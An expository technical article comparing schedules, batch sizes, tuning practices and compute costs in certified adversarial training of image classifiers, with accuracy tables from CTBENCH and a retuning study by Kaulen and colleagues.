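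The usual explanation, that ramps help keep interval bounds from exploding, doesn't easily account for SABR's long ramps. In its published configurations at 2/255, the final radius of the box used for interval bounds was less than 0.1/255, so the bounds had much less room to explode than those of plain IBP. Yet its ramps were the longest at 2/255. The ramp also raises the strength of the PGD attack, whose radius in these runs was more than twice the training radius. This gradual increase in attack strength might have helped, although SABR did best with short ramps on TinyImageNet, where its boxes were even smaller.

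### Longer ramps or more weight on the ordinary loss?

According to Kaulen and colleagues, plain IBP gives better combinations of clean and certified accuracy when training spends more time on the ordinary loss, through larger values of κ combined with longer warm-ups and ramp-ups. They also call the κ transition "crucial" for CROWN-IBP. SABR gained from longer ramps on CIFAR-10 but shorter ones on TinyImageNet, and MTL-IBP gained from more warm-up epochs at 2/255.

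The next table compares older results with the retuned networks, which Kaulen and colleagues matched with the CTBENCH results. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then certified accuracy, in per cent.

| Dataset and radius | Method | Earlier papers | CTBENCH | Retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 66.84 / 52.85 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 71.52 / 53.97 | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
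| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.94 / 34.97 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 46.29 / 33.38 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 52.47 / 34.41 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 25.92 / 17.87 | 26.77 / 19.82 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CROWN-IBP | 25.62 / 17.93 | 28.44 / 22.14 | 30.82 / 22.20 |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, plain IBP's clean accuracy rose by 2.5 points over CTBENCH, while its certified accuracy rose by only 0.07 points, far less than the variation between runs. If the longer ramp helped at this radius, it did so by preserving clean accuracy.

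The κ schedule could produce the same pattern even if the ramp had no effect. Zhang and colleagues had seen a similar tradeoff when they ended κ at 1/2 instead of 0.

The retuned networks used similar κ values. Some final κ values in the published tables exceed the starting ones, which the search did not allow. The search set the final κ as a fraction of the starting κ, so the tables probably list that fraction. If so, the three IBP networks at 8/255 ended with κ at about 0.72, 0.50 and 0.46. As the final κ fell, certified accuracy rose from 28.33% to 32.83% to 35.35%, and clean accuracy fell from 62.20% to 56.87% to 50.98%. The DeepMind team had used the middle value, 1/2, in 2018.

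CROWN-IBP improved the most over CTBENCH at 2/255, gaining 8.7 points in clean accuracy and 3.8 in certified accuracy. Its published ramps at that radius were shorter than the benchmark's, so a longer ramp can't be the cause. One likely cause is loss fusion, which Mao and colleagues used and Kaulen and colleagues turned off on CIFAR-10. Shi and colleagues had already found that loss fusion is very harmful at this radius.

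The search also found a β schedule very similar to the one Zhang and colleagues used in 2019. The weight on the linear bounds ended at or near zero at 8/255 and stayed close to 1 at 2/255.

On TinyImageNet, both of plain IBP's accuracies improved, even though none of its three published ramps was longer than CTBENCH's 80 epochs. For CROWN-IBP on the same dataset, Kaulen and colleagues got better results with a lower weight on the ramp-up penalties.

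### More epochs but fewer updates

Kaulen and colleagues trained with batches of 512 images to make full use of modern graphics cards, whereas earlier work on CIFAR-10 usually used 128. An epoch therefore contained about 98 weight updates instead of 391, which changes the comparison considerably:

| Ramp-up on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Epochs | Batch size | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | 1,600 | 1,600 | 50,000 |
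| Shi and colleagues | 80 | 128 | 31,300 |
| Mao and colleagues | 120 | 128 | 46,900 |
| Kaulen and colleagues, shortest | 102 | 512 | 10,000 |
| Kaulen and colleagues, longest | 163 | 512 | 16,000 |

The longest retuned ramp had about a third as many updates as the CTBENCH ramp. Matching the benchmark's number of updates would have taken about 480 epochs, far more than the search allowed. Higher learning rates made up for some of the difference. The network with the longest ramp used a learning rate of 0.001, twice the benchmark's.

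The large batches might be why longer ramps did well. Larger batches mean fewer updates per epoch, so if the weights need a certain number of updates to adapt to a growing radius, they would need more epochs. A ramp of 120 or 160 epochs could then suit batches of 512 but be unnecessarily long for batches of 128. The team's preliminary experiments suggested that large batches hurt certified training, but the published study doesn't compare ramp lengths at different batch sizes.

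Total training length was also fixed, at 160 or 260 epochs on CIFAR-10, so each epoch added to the ramp left one fewer at the full radius. With four warm-up epochs and a 163-epoch ramp, plain IBP had 93 epochs left at 8/255. The search shows how to divide a run of a given length, but not whether 260 epochs are better than 160, or whether the best ramp would be even longer in a longer run.

The accuracies are somewhat optimistic, because the main search chose settings by their results on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues call this common practice "clearly problematic". They repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training images held out for tuning. The new fronts were worse for all four methods at 2/255 and nearly always worse at 8/255. Some of the drop could come from training on fewer images, if the final networks were not trained on the held-out ones.

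The search also trained each network only once, so some may be on the front because of a lucky run. Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of up to half a point as insignificant because that was the largest standard deviation they saw when they repeated training with three random seeds. An experiment that kept a tuned configuration and changed only its ramp-up would avoid most of these problems and need far fewer than 300 training runs.

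### Longer training for other goals

Robustness to actual attacks is another reason to train for longer. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) tuned Exp-IBP, a relative of MTL-IBP, for this purpose. Compared with adversarial training, it did better on longer schedules and shallower networks. At large radii on CIFAR-10, even plain IBP beat adversarial training that used a ten-step PGD attack. These results measure resistance to the attacks tried, which is a weaker standard than proof, so they don't show that longer training would also improve certified accuracy.

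A gentler schedule can also matter for other kinds of network. Xie and Alanwar trained small versions of Mamba, a network that reads text of any length with a fixed-size memory. They wanted proofs that would hold however much altered text the network had read. On one task, a gentler schedule alone was enough to keep most of these proofs. Adding a loss term designed for the same purpose pushed clean accuracy below 78% in two of three runs.

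### Where the computing time goes now

Verifying a network now takes longer than training it. In CTBENCH, the MTL-IBP network at 2/255 took about 10 hours to train and 75 hours to verify on one graphics card. Verification alone took longer than the old 3,200-epoch run of plain IBP, which needed 45 GPU-hours, although the cards were different.

Tuning multiplies the time needed for both. Kaulen and colleagues report these times for CNN-7, in hours on a machine with one H100 graphics card. The first figure in each cell is for tuning, and the second is for complete verification of the resulting front.

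| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 96 / 226 | 159 / 494 | 758 / 408 |
| CROWN-IBP | 318 / 752 | 457 / 202 | 1,568 / 210 |
| SABR | 227 / 1,590 | 297 / 518 | 1,495 / 888 |
| MTL-IBP | 237 / 1,315 | 340 / 391 | 1,577 / 208 |

For plain IBP at 8/255, 300 training runs took 159 hours, or about 32 minutes each. Verifying 13 networks took 494 hours, or about 38 hours each, so verifying one of these networks took about 70 times as long as training it.

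If training time is proportional to the number of epochs, shortening the schedule from 260 epochs back to 160 would cut tuning by about 61 hours, only 9% of the 653-hour total. The saving would matter more on TinyImageNet, where tuning took longer than verification for every method.

Shortening the verifier's time limit saves much more time on CIFAR-10. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit from 1,000 seconds per image to 100, the verification time at 2/255 fell from 1,311 hours to 208 for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 for SABR, and most of the same networks stayed on the front. Reducing the number of training runs in the search worsened the results more. Fifty runs per search were often enough for a good approximation, but in some cases important improvements appeared only after 75.
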